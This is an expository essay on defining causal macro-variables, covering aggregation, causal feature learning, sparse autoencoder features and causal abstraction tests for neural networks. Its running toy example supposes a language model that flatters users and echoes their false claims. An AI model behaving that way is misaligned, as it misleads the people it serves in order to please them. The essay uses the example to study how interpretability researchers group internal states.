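Epidemiologists discuss the same problem under the name of consistency. A common version requires every way of setting X to a value to lead to the same or nearly the same distribution of outcomes. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argue that studies of obesity and mortality don't meet this requirement. Those studies don't specify how people's body mass index (BMI) would change, and different methods of changing it may lead to different mortality even if the same person ends up with the same BMI. For example, exercise might prevent more deaths than dieting. Hernán and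 Taubman suggest that studying behaviors people can modify may be better for policy than studying obesity itself.

Pearl rejects this in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018). He interprets P(death | do(obesity = x)) as the probability of death under a minimal, hypothetical change that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact. Diet and exercise only crudely approximate that change, but their side effects don't make the effect of obesity itself undefined. On this view, consistency is a theorem about counterfactuals rather than an assumption that a study could violate, as Pearl had already argued in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*.

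Pearl's best argument is an analogy with physics. We can't change the pressure in a tire without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, each of which has side effects, yet we still say that tire pressure has a definite effect on how bumpy a ride is. Doctors likewise regard blood pressure as a cause, though they can alter it in many ways. Treating such variables as causes also has a practical benefit. Researchers who know the effect of smoking on cancer can work out what to expect from advertising bans, taxes and school programs, whereas an estimate for one advertising ban may not carry over to another country.

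But the analogy works because a tire's effect on the ride depends on the pressure and hardly on which combination of volume, temperature and gas produced it. The effect of pressure is therefore determinate, as in the second cholesterol example. In the first example, even an intervention on total cholesterol with no side effects has to raise either HDL or LDL, and the two give different results. Pearl's paper allows for this ambiguity. It concedes that BMI is a coarse proxy and that obesity should ideally be a vector of many factors, and it notes that partly specified actions such as "paint the wall red or blue" produce a range of values. "Set total cholesterol to medium" is also a partly specified action.

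Dong draws a similar distinction. If exercise and dieting give different results only because exercise helps the heart directly, the interventions are fat-handed and obesity may still be a good variable. Researchers could estimate the direct benefit of exercise separately and subtract it. But if fat tissue itself leads to disease through pathways that differ greatly from case to case, the effect of obesity is ill-defined, and subtraction won't fix that. Physiologists would have to determine which is true, and Dong finds nothing in Hernán and Taubman's argument that settles the question. Conflicting studies alone can't settle it either, since both problems produce them.

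### Saying how to set the total

One remedy is to specify which component will change, as Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) do in *Causal Models with Constraints*. Ordinary causal models let someone set every variable at once, even to an LDL of 120, an HDL of 70 and a total of 180, which is impossible because the components add up to more than the total. Beckers and colleagues add the definition of the total to the model as a constraint, along with an operation that disconnects a variable from its usual causes. If someone sets the total to a new value and disconnects only LDL, the other components keep their values and LDL makes up the difference. If they disconnect all the components, the manipulation is ambiguous again, because the components can take any values that add up to the new total.

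They also give a geometric example. A point lies on a plane at, say, (3, 4), and someone wants to change its horizontal coordinate, x, to 4. Sliding the point sideways takes it to (4, 4), moving it directly away from the origin takes it to about (4, 5.3), and rotating it around the origin takes it to (4, 3). Each is a reasonable way to "change only x", but the first keeps the height fixed, the second keeps the angle fixed, and the third keeps the distance from the origin fixed.

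Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, instead define each macro-intervention with a probability distribution over its realizers, so its effect is always well defined. When there is no reason to prefer another distribution, they propose a "natural macro-intervention", which keeps the realizers in the proportions in which they normally occur.

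In the first cholesterol example, 12 percent of people have medium total cholesterol because only HDL is high, and 32 percent because only LDL is. A natural intervention therefore assigns people at random to the two realizers in a ratio of 12 to 32, and the resulting probability of heart disease is

(0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44 ≈ 0.61.

This is also the observed rate of heart disease among people whose total cholesterol is medium. Zhu and colleagues prove that the two rates always match if no common cause affects both the components and the outcome. Under that condition, one can predict the effect of the natural intervention from observational data on the total and the outcome alone, which makes this intervention attractive.

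A health agency can use the figure of 0.61 to predict how many people would get heart disease if it brought a large group to medium total cholesterol in the usual mix of ways. The figure is of little use to a doctor treating one patient, whose risk would be either 0.1 or 0.8. It also does not predict the result of any particular drug, unless the drug reproduces the usual mix. It can even mislead someone looking for the best treatment. The corresponding rates for low and high total cholesterol are 0.4 and 0.3, so medium looks like the worst level to aim for, although the safest state in the table is a medium one.

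Like the error rate at S = 1, the number also depends on how common each realizer is. In a country with identical biology where HDL is high with probability 0.4 and LDL with probability 0.2, the same calculation gives about 0.29. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on context but note that it causes no trouble in equilibrium thermodynamics, because a gas at a given pressure and volume has the same distribution of microscopic states whether someone set those quantities or only observed them.

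Even within one population, there may be more than one set of "usual proportions". If diet affects cholesterol, people on different diets may reach a medium total with different proportions, so a researcher could use either the proportions for everyone or those for people on the same diet. Zhu and colleagues show that for a chain such as diet, cholesterol and heart disease, the choice makes no difference exactly when diet gives no further information about heart disease once we know total cholesterol. Researchers can check this condition using only the macro-variables.

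A natural intervention can be hard to carry out. To raise total shampoo sales this way, a retailer with thousands of kinds of shampoo would have to draw a sales figure for each product from the right distribution and then meet every one of those targets. Someone who can control the components that precisely has less need to work with the total.

### Confounding that depends on the realizers

The choice of realizers affects more than the size of an effect. Zhu and colleagues describe two identical shops that each sell two products at different prices. Sales of the two products vary independently, and each owner wants to know how total revenue depends on the total number of items sold. If the prices are $1 and $3 and sales of both products vary by the same amount, each extra item sold in past data goes with an extra $2 of revenue on average.

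The owner of shop A sets total sales by a natural intervention, finds that revenue rises by $2 per item, as in the past data, and concludes that nothing confounds the relationship. The owner of shop B waits to see how much of the $1 product sells, then adjusts the advertising for the $3 product until total sales hit the target. Every extra item is a $3 product, so revenue rises by $3 per item. Because the past data showed $2, this owner concludes that some hidden factor must have distorted that data.

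No outside factor affects both sales and revenue in either shop, so shop B's owner could waste a lot of time searching for one. In shop B, sales of the $1 product, which the owner left alone, act as the confounder. They rose and fell with total sales in past data, but not in the experiment. Zhu and colleagues would count this as confounding because they define confounding between macro-variables as any difference between the observational and interventional distributions. It arguably isn't confounding in the usual sense, since the "confounder" is part of the cause.

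A third owner stops selling the $3 product and reaches every target with the $1 product alone. Revenue is now exactly $1 times total sales. No causal model that contains only total sales, revenue and hidden noise can fit both this result and the past data. To fit this result, such a model would have to make revenue depend on total sales alone, but in the past data revenue varied even when total sales were the same.

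Ambiguous manipulation can also hide real confounding, which may be the more dangerous case. Suppose that customers who buy an item on promotion also buy one at full price. Promotions are then a common cause of full-price sales and total revenue. Zhu and colleagues show that if the full prices differ enough from one another, the owner can choose a way of setting full-price sales that makes the experimental results match the observational ones exactly. This choice cancels out the confounding, but the common cause is still there. Agreement between the observed and experimental effects of an aggregate therefore doesn't rule out a common cause. Similarly, a common cause may still be present when reading and editing a direction in a language model give matching results.

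### Two averages and the direction of causation

The way an aggregate is set can change the direction of causation, as well as create or hide a confounder. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) give a small example in *Phenomenological Causality*. X₁ causes Y₁, with Y₁ = X₁, and Y₂ causes X₂, with X₂ = Y₂. The macro-variables are the averages X̄ = (X₁ + X₂)/2 and Ȳ = (Y₁ + Y₂)/2.

Two teams experiment carefully on the same system. The first can act only on X₁ and Y₁. Raising X₁ by 2 also raises Y₁ by 2, so X̄ and Ȳ both rise by 1. Raising Y₁ by 2 raises Ȳ by 1 but leaves X̄ unchanged. The team concludes that X̄ causes Ȳ and not the other way around. The second team can act only on X₂ and Y₂. Raising Y₂ changes both averages, while raising X₂ changes only X̄, so this team concludes that Ȳ causes X̄.

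Janzing and Garrido Mejia think that everyday causal claims are often ambiguous in this way. A town can reduce the traffic on a road by imposing a low speed limit, which sends drivers onto other roads, or by running more buses, which doesn't. Whether less traffic on that road means more traffic elsewhere therefore depends on what the town did. They propose making this dependence explicit by listing the available elementary actions and defining the direction of causation relative to that list. X causes Y if every action on the list either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X unchanged and changes the relation. They admit it may be worrying that the status of one action depends on which others are on the list, but they see no way to avoid this when inspecting the system's parts doesn't settle the matter.

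In the example with the averages, the two teams contradict each other about X̄ and Ȳ, but neither has found anything that conflicts with the arrows from X₁ to Y₁ and from Y₂ to X₂. They could resolve their disagreement by inspecting the parts and reporting which of the four quantities they changed.

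## Grouping states by their effects

The two teams that studied the averages chose their variables first and ran into the ambiguity later. Another approach is to start from the micro-states, find the effects of each one, and group those with the same effects. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) developed a method for this, causal feature learning, in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*. The rule behind it, which Eberhardt gives in *Causal Macro Variables*, is to merge states that have the same causal effect unless merging them would make a manipulation ambiguous. A variable built this way has determinate effects by construction.

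### Observational and causal partitions

The standard example is a neuron that responds to black-and-white pictures. Two hidden events, each with a probability of one half, determine what a picture contains. One adds a horizontal bar, which makes the neuron more likely to fire. The other adds a vertical bar, which has no effect on the neuron, but this event also directly makes the neuron more likely to fire. *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (Chalupka, 2017) gives the probabilities behind this table.

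| Picture contains | Chance of firing when the picture occurs naturally | Chance of firing when someone sets the picture |
|---|---|---|
| neither bar | 0 | 0.17 |
| vertical bar only | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| horizontal bar only | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| both bars | 1 | 0.83 |

In natural pictures, the neuron fires more when there is a vertical bar because the bar is a sign of the hidden event. Drawing a vertical bar by hand doesn't cause the event, which still happens half the time. So without a horizontal bar, the neuron fires at 0.17, the average of 0 and 0.34, whether or not the picture has a vertical bar.

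Let I be the picture and T the outcome, which here is whether the neuron fires. Two pictures i and j belong to the same class of the observational partition if

P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j),

and to the same class of the causal partition if

P(T | do(I = i)) = P(T | do(I = j)).

The table has four observational classes but two causal ones. The causal classes define a macro-variable, the presence of a horizontal bar. Chalupka and colleagues call the vertical bar a spurious correlate because it helps predict the outcome without affecting it.

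### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In this example, we can get from the observational partition to the causal one by merging classes, without splitting any. The Causal Coarsening Theorem shows that this is almost always true. Jiji Zhang pointed out an error in an early version of the theorem, and Chalupka gives a corrected version.

The theorem concerns a state I, an outcome T and a hidden common cause H, all of them discrete. The outcome must come after the state and have no influence on it. The "confounding partition" groups two states together if, for every value of H, they are equally likely. Among the joint distributions of I, T and H that have a given causal partition and a given confounding partition, those in which some observational class mixes states with different effects form a set of measure zero.

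Exceptions require a coincidence. Suppose the hidden event affected the neuron exactly as strongly as a horizontal bar does, so that the neuron fired with probability 0 with neither influence, 0.5 with one and 1 with both. In natural data, the neuron would fire at a rate of 0.5 both for pictures with only a vertical bar and for pictures with only a horizontal bar, so these pictures would share an observational class. But setting the picture to one with only a vertical bar would give a rate of 0.25, and setting it to one with only a horizontal bar would give 0.75. Any difference in strength between the two influences, however small, puts the pictures in separate observational classes. The proof shows that, in general, states with different effects look alike in observational data only if confounding exactly cancels the difference. This condition is a polynomial equation in the probabilities,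 and its solutions take up no volume in the space of distributions.

However, a near-coincidence has nonzero measure. If the two firing rates were 0.50 and 0.51, the theorem would still hold, but a researcher with a few hundred observations couldn't tell the classes apart and would probably merge them.

The theorem also can't show that a domain has useful macro-variables. It is a coincidence too, in the measure-theoretic sense, for two states to have exactly the same observed probabilities, unless something makes those probabilities equal. Chalupka starts by assuming that macro-variables exist and make them equal.

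The theorem greatly reduces the number of experiments needed to find the causal partition. A picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. Instead of testing each one, an experimenter needs only four tests, one for each observational class.

### Cluster, test and merge

In outline, the procedure has three steps.

1. Cluster. Use passively collected data to estimate the distribution of the outcome for each state, and group the states whose estimates match.
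2. Test. Pick one state from each group, set it repeatedly, and record the outcomes.
3. Merge. Combine the groups whose tested members produced the same distribution of outcomes.

The neuron's firing rates in the four tests are 0.17, 0.17, 0.83 and 0.83, so the four groups merge into two. A classifier can then learn to assign new pictures to these two groups.

To check whether such a classifier has found the real cause, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt use what they call a manipulator function. Given a state i and a target class k, it returns the state in class k that is closest to i:

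M(i, k) = the state j in class k that minimizes the distance d(i, j).

An ideal manipulator would remove a horizontal bar by changing one pixel, since a horizontal bar must be a complete row. It would leave any vertical bar unchanged.

In one experiment, Chalupka and colleagues simulated the neuron and trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, on the labels from the procedure above. They then used the network to alter pictures in ways meant to switch the causal variable on or off. They ran each altered picture through the simulation to find its true effect, added the results to the training data, and trained the network again. In the first round, almost 40 percent of the alterations failed. After twenty rounds, only 6 percent failed, and the network had learned to add and remove horizontal bars while ignoring vertical ones.

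The first network often failed, even though its training pictures had correct causal labels, because the altered pictures were unlike the ones it had learned from. Each failure revealed a picture that the network had put in the wrong group. The manipulator chooses the closest picture, which tends to leave other variables unchanged, but the procedure doesn't check whether they are.

### One set of states, several partitions

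Suppose the team with the toy model of sycophancy also measures user satisfaction, and that users are satisfied with probability 0.5 when p is off and 0.9 when p is on.

| a (echo the false claim) | p (flatter the user) | Chance of a wrong answer | Chance of a satisfied user | Sentences added to the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
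| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 |

The causal partition for wrong answers has two classes, a off and a on. The two states with S = 1 fall into different classes, so the method would not have produced the score S for this outcome. The partition for user satisfaction also has two classes, p off and p on. The partition for reply length has three classes, one for each value of S. A team that cares about both accuracy and satisfaction has to distinguish all four states.

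The team might arrive at a finer grouping than the first one if it used its logs. If p tends to come on when questions are hard, and the model makes more mistakes on hard questions regardless of p, the error rates in the logs will differ between p on and p off. If the team instead set each of the four states on a random sample of questions, that difference would disappear, and the team could merge the states that differ only in p.

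A causal partition is always relative to an outcome, like the single variables that Dong discusses. In Chalupka and colleagues' simulation of 100 neurons, a vertical bar in the picture causes a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8, and a horizontal bar causes the pulse with the same probability. "Vertical bar present" is a good causal variable for the rhythm but an ambiguous one for the pulse, because a picture with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0.8 if it also has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't.

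The choice of outcome also determines how much the method can simplify. If the outcome is a language model's full list of next-token probabilities, almost any change to the activations will slightly alter some of them, so nearly every internal state would get its own class. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that macro-variables may be barely coarser than the micro-variables. They propose coarsening the outcome first, for instance to "wrong answer or not", and then looking for the matching partition of the causes. Activations raise a further difficulty because they are continuous and the theorem covers only discrete variables. Chalupka noted in 2017 that nobody had extended it to continuous macro-variables.

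### Differences that matter to a decision

Exact equality is a demanding standard even when the outcome is simple. Kinney and Watson (2020) illustrate this in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* with invented probabilities for a person's age at death.

| Person smokes | Under 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
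| another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| nothing | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

Causal feature learning puts the two kinds of smoker in separate groups, although their chances never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points. In its general form, the method also groups two outcomes if they are as likely as each other under every setting of the cause. Here it would group dying before 50 with dying after 90.

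Kinney and Watson propose grouping states by what matters to a decision-maker. Two settings of the cause are equivalent if both maximize the person's expected utility or if neither does. Two outcomes are equivalent if the person values them equally under every setting of the cause. With the utilities they assume, not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, compared with 1,772 for smoking Marlboro and 1,729 for smoking other brands. Neither kind of smoking maximizes expected utility, so they form one group, "smoker". Dying young and dying old stay separate because the person values them differently.

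One might object that the output of such an algorithm only reflects the interests someone gave it as input. Kinney and Watson answer that scientific discovery always serves some goal. Their answer seems fair, since picking an outcome already reflects an interest, and which choice is best still depends on what causes what.

The more serious drawback is that the cause variable can now have at most two values, "best" and "not best". Suppose that in the toy model a satisfied user is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth −2. The expected utilities of the four states, in the order of the earlier table, are 0.3, 0.7, −1.1 and −0.7. Only flattery without false agreement is "best", so the harmless state with both features off is grouped with the two states in which the model echoes false claims. Setting the variable to "not best" then leads to a wrong answer with probability 0.1 or 0.8, depending on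 which state is used. This brings back the ambiguity that causal feature learning removed. It matters to anyone who needs to know how bad the other options are, but not to someone who only wants to pick the best one.

A more cautious way to ignore trivial differences is to set a tolerance. The team could merge states whose error rates differ by less than, say, two percentage points. This limit would have to hold for every pair of states in a group, because a series of small differences can add up to a large one.

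### Grouping states by resemblance

Standard clustering algorithms group states by resemblance, regardless of their effects. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) compared the two approaches on 13,140 pairs of maps showing weekly average winds and sea temperatures over the equatorial Pacific between 1979 and 2014. Its method grouped the temperature maps by how they related to the wind, with no information about when El Niño had occurred. In one of the four resulting groups, about three-quarters of the maps met the usual threshold for at least a mild El Niño. The k-means algorithm, which groups maps by similarity, never isolated El Niño more precisely, even with 16 groups.

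That study used only the first step of the procedure, because researchers can't control the winds over the Pacific. The theorem also assumes there is no feedback, but wind and sea temperature influence each other. The groups are therefore hypotheses about causes, and Chalupka and colleagues suggest testing them in detailed climate models.

Grouping states by similarity can also separate states that have the same effects. In the simulation of 100 neurons, half of the neurons don't respond to the picture and fall into a strong rhythm of their own about half the time. Clustering the recordings by appearance would split every true class in two, based on whether this irrelevant rhythm is present.

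### Sparse autoencoder features

Interpretability researchers often find their groupings with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a common version, the autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from the list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c.

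ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each d is a direction in the space of activations. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ)

as small as possible on average. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few directions at a time. Researchers call each entry of f a feature, and they usually name it after the texts on which it is most active.

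A sparse autoencoder's feature is a macro-variable, since many internal states give it the same value. The training objective rewards directions that help describe which patterns occur together in the activations, without reference to the model's output, and two states can share a pattern that later layers use in different ways. The Causal Coarsening Theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to groups of states that predict the same outcome, and the autoencoder doesn't group states that way.

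One known fault of these dictionaries is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. For example, a feature for legal text might be replaced by features for contracts, statutes and court rulings. A researcher can test how each of these features affects the outcome. If all three have the same effect, the dictionary is merely too fine, and the researcher can merge them.

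Feature absorption is harder to repair. Suppose one feature stands for cities and another for Paris. Since Paris is always a city, the autoencoder can use fewer features by including the "city" direction in the Paris feature. The city feature then fires for London and Rome but not for Paris. Its "off" state now includes both texts that mention no city and texts about Paris, which may affect the model's answers differently. Merging classes can't fix this, because these texts are already in the same class. A researcher who switches the city feature off everywhere would also leave intact the model's information that Paris is a city.

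Recent experiments have found features whose effects don't match their labels. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) edited features in two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, varying the strength of the edit and the number of features edited together. They chose features that, judging by the texts that activated them most, represented an AI's disclaimers about itself. Under steering, the Qwen model switched to a contemplative voice and the Gemma model to a collective "we". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes when a feature is active, not what the feature does when it is turned up.

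They also found three features, pointing in nearly perpendicular directions, that could compensate for one another. Suppressing any one of them left the model's performance on unrelated control tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced its output on those tasks to placeholder text. Someone who tested the features only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered much to those tasks, so the variable to consider when explaining performance on them is the joint state of all three.

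A feature's effect may also change with the text around it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering effects vary across inputs and are sometimes the opposite of what was intended. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes that this happens because a feature's interpretation can break down when the data change. Some researchers have tried to reduce an edit's side effects on other features, but on this view that doesn't solve the problem.

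A feature whose effects vary in this way can still be useful as a causal variable. A feature that means "repeat the previous name" should favor different tokens in different conversations, yet its role would be the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* raises this possibility and therefore looks for a stable pattern across a feature's effects, instead of requiring each edit to favor the same tokens. Whether the feature's effect counts as uniform depends on how one describes the outcome. The feature could make the model more likely to repeat the previous name in every conversation, even though it wouldn't make the model more likely to say "Alice" in most of them.

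If the effect still varies under the best description available, researchers need to know which features are affected. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict this before anyone edits the model. Its main test uses 300 features of Gemma-2-2B and 2,048 contexts. The properties it tries to predict include how stable each feature's effect is across contexts and how far the effect spreads to other features. Such predictions could help researchers choose which features to test first, but they would still have to edit the model to find out whether a particular feature has a uniform effect.

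## Causal abstraction between a simple model and a network

Causal feature learning builds one variable for one outcome, but interpretability researchers often propose a whole algorithm, with its own intermediate variables, and claim that a network carries it out. For the toy model of sycophancy, the algorithm might be "decide whether to echo the user's claim, then answer accordingly". A researcher can check the proposal by setting a variable in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and comparing the answers. If the answers match for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

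### Intervening before or after simplifying

To compare two models, we need an abstraction map, written τ, that translates detailed states into simple ones. For a team that uses the sycophancy score, τ maps the pair (a, p) to the single number S = a + p.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, add a second map, ω, which pairs each permitted intervention on the detailed model with an intervention on the simple one. There are then two ways to predict what an intervention i will do. We can intervene on the detailed model and apply τ to the result, or we can translate i with ω and intervene on the simple model. The simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if both routes always lead to the same distribution. With L for the detailed (low-level) model and H for the simple (high-level) one,

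τ(P_L under do(i)) = P_H under do(ω(i)), for every permitted i.

The map ω must also meet two conditions. First, every permitted intervention on the simple model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model, so that the simple model makes no predictions about changes nobody could carry out. Second, when a larger intervention includes a smaller one, as removing two light bulbs from a room includes removing one of them, the translation of the larger must include the translation of the smaller.

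Averages can pass this test. Suppose each of several outputs is a weighted sum of the same inputs plus noise. Rubenstein and colleagues show that a model containing only the average input and the average output is an exact transformation if the weights from each input add up to the same total. Raising an input by one unit then adds the same amount to the total output, whichever input it is. The shops with two products don't meet this condition, because one more item adds $1 or $3 to revenue depending on the product.

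Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformation is too permissive because it compares only distributions, and only for the interventions that someone chose to permit. Suppose the team permits just two edits to the toy model, switching both features off and switching both on. A model that contains only S and the observed error rates of 10, 45 and 80 percent then counts as an exact transformation of the toy model, because neither edit sets S to 1 and the 45 percent figure is correct for the mix of realizers in the logs.

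Beckers and Halpern tighten the definition in two steps. They first require the models to match under every distribution of background conditions, because a convenient distribution could hide a difference. Then they have τ determine ω, instead of letting ω be chosen freely. An edit now counts as setting S to 1 only if τ maps the states it leaves possible onto exactly the states in which S is 1. Switching p on and a off meets this condition, but switching a on and leaving p alone doesn't count as setting S to any value, because S could end up as 1 or 2. A simple model that meets both requirements is called a τ-abstraction.

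A *strong* abstraction must also allow every intervention on the simple model, so the team could no longer leave out S = 1. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats strong abstraction as the ordinary case of causal abstraction. *Constructive* abstraction is narrower still. The detailed variables must fall into separate groups, with each high-level variable computed from its own group. Beckers and Halpern expect this kind to be the most useful in practice.

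Letting τ fix ω also partly addresses the worry about Sofia, who decided which of Omar's actions counted as interventions by looking at the results. Because τ determines which edits count as which interventions, a researcher who writes down τ before the experiment can't base that decision on the results, but one who chooses τ afterwards still can.

Requiring a perfect match may be too strict. A commenter on John Wentworth's review *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* remarks that nobody minds if a theory of room temperature fails when someone freezes half the room and burns the other half so that the average stays the same. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) instead measures how far apart the two routes end up, averaged over likely interventions. Wentworth had cited fluid dynamics, as a simplified model of colliding particles, to argue against one of Beckers and Halpern's conjectures.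 The example turned out not to be a τ-abstraction, and Wentworth concluded that the definition applies to fewer cases than it had seemed to.

### The abstract invariance condition

In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) determine when a grouping allows at least one correct simple model, for constructive abstractions with discrete variables. They build τ in two stages, first grouping variables and then grouping the values of each group. For example, a nutritionist might put carbohydrates, fat and protein into one group, then treat two meals as equivalent if they have the same number of calories, calculated as 4 × carbohydrates + 9 × fat + 4 × protein.

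Their abstract invariance condition is a formal ban on ambiguous groupings. Let F(v, u) be the values that the detailed model's equations produce from a state v and background conditions u. The condition is that

if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τ(F(v₁, u)) = τ(F(v₂, u)) for every u.

Two states may share a macro-value only if they have the same downstream effects at the macro level. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a simple model can match the detailed one on all observational, interventional and counterfactual questions if and only if the detailed model, or one equivalent to it on all those questions, meets this condition. In their version of the example, LDL minus HDL meets the condition, but total cholesterol does not.

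For a network, we can think of u as the prompt. In the toy model, suppose that 10 percent of prompts lead to a wrong answer whether or not a is on, 70 percent lead to one only when a is on, and 20 percent never do. This reproduces the error rates of 0.1 with a off and 0.8 with a on. On the 70 percent of prompts where a matters, the two realizers of S = 1 lead to different answers, so S fails. The feature a passes, because two states with the same a can differ only in p, which doesn't affect the answer. If the outcome is instead the reply's length, S also passes.

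The abstract invariance condition is stricter than the condition behind a causal partition because it applies to each prompt, not to averages over prompts. For example, one feature might make a model fail every history question and another might make it fail every chemistry question, where each subject accounts for a tenth of the questions. Switching on either feature gives the same error rate, so causal feature learning would group the two states together. The abstract invariance condition keeps them separate because a model that merged them could not predict which questions the network would get wrong. A safety team that needs only the overall error rate could accept the coarser grouping.

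A simple model can be wrong even when its grouping of variables satisfies the condition. Xia and Bareinboim describe a drug given in two doses that helps only wealthy patients, who are also the most likely to take both. They group the doses into one variable, "treated", which is on only if the patient takes both. This grouping satisfies the condition. A simple model fitted to the observed data predicts that 85 percent of people would recover if everyone had to take both doses, but the true figure is 50 percent. A different model with the same two variables predicts the correct figure. So the condition rules out ambiguity, but confounding can still make a model wrong.

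### Ambiguous groupings as random choices

Most compressed descriptions of a complicated system will break the condition, because compression usually discards information that matters. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) keep such descriptions usable by interpreting setting a macro-variable as a random choice among its realizers, weighted by how often each one occurs given the variable's own causes.

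Their example has two insurance companies and three plans, of which plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. The chance that a claim succeeds is 0.9 under plan 1, 0.1 under plan 2 and 0.9 under plan 3. "Give the customer a cheap plan" is therefore ambiguous, because the chance of success depends on which cheap plan the customer gets. The first company sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, and the second company does the reverse. The new interpretation weights the cheap plans by how often each company sells them, so a claim under a cheap plan succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second.

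This resembles the natural macro-intervention of Zhu and colleagues, with proportions that depend on the circumstances. In the detailed model, the company affects a claim only through the plan. Because the proportions vary, the company still matters in the simple model after someone has fixed the plan as "cheap". The simple model's causal diagram therefore needs an extra arrow from company to claim, which makes up for the information that the label "cheap" leaves out. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such arrows and prove that the enlarged diagram captures all the constraints on the simple variables.

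The same treatment would give S = 1 a definite effect in each kind of conversation. But an edit to a network normally makes a particular change rather than a random draw from the usual mix, so the random interpretation helps more with forecasting than with control.

### Swapping states between inputs

So far τ has been a given formula. For a network, researchers have to find which part of the internal state, if any, corresponds to each variable of the algorithm. They test a guess with interchange interventions, which replace the state of part of the network on one input with the state of that same part on another input.

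Researchers often use a task for this purpose that presents two pairs of items. The correct answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. For the input A A B C, only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. For D E F F, only the second pair matches, so the answer is also no. If we replace the first pair's result in A A B C with the one from D E F F, the algorithm has two results of "no match" and answers yes. A researcher who thinks that certain neurons store the first pair's result can copy their activations from D E F F to A A B C. If the network also switches to yes, that is good evidence for the hypothesis, because the network answered no to both original inputs.

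Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. IIA can be fairly high even when the variable is ambiguous. For example, a simplified version of the toy model might answer wrongly exactly when a is on, while the team's algorithm predicts the answer from S alone. The team tests the algorithm by copying both features from another run. If the four possible states are equally common in those runs, the algorithm is right when S is 0 or 2, and in one of the two states in which S = 1. The IIA is then 75 percent, which could make the algorithm look like a decent approximation. If the team copies only from runs in which S is 0 or 2, the IIA rises to 100 percent. An algorithm that predicts the answer from a would score 100 percent in both tests.

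Early work of this kind matched variables to sets of neurons. Because networks tend to spread information across many neurons, Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a better set of coordinates than individual neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in a general form. A reversible alignment map φ turns a layer's activations h into an equally long list of new coordinates. The researcher reserves a block of these coordinates for each of the algorithm's variables and leaves the rest unassigned. An interchange intervention then has three steps.

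1. Compute φ(h) for the base input and for the source input.
2. Replace the chosen block in the base list with the same block from the source list.
3. Convert the edited list back into activations with φ⁻¹, and let the remaining layers run.

In the original version, φ multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix, which amounts to rotating the space (or reflecting it). Training adjusts φ by gradient descent so that the network agrees with the algorithm after swaps. Let xₙ be the base input in the nth training example and yₙ the answer that the algorithm gives after the corresponding swap. DAS minimizes

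L(φ) = −Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ, swapₙ),

where p is the probability that the edited network assigns to that answer. The researcher then measures IIA on swaps that were not in the training set.

DAS checks only the network's final answer, and a low loss counts as evidence that the blocks hold the intended variables. DAS also learns the map from the results the map is supposed to predict, which is similar to how Sofia tested her model. Whether this is a serious problem depends on how much freedom φ has.

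### A map that can match anything

If φ can be any reversible function, the problem is as serious as it could be. Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

- there are only countably many possible inputs, as is true of finite strings of tokens;
- different inputs produce different states at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input;
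- at every layer, for each possible answer, some state would make the rest of the network give that answer;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

The theorem covers swaps that use values the network itself produces, either on some input or after earlier swaps. These are the swaps that researchers make in practice.

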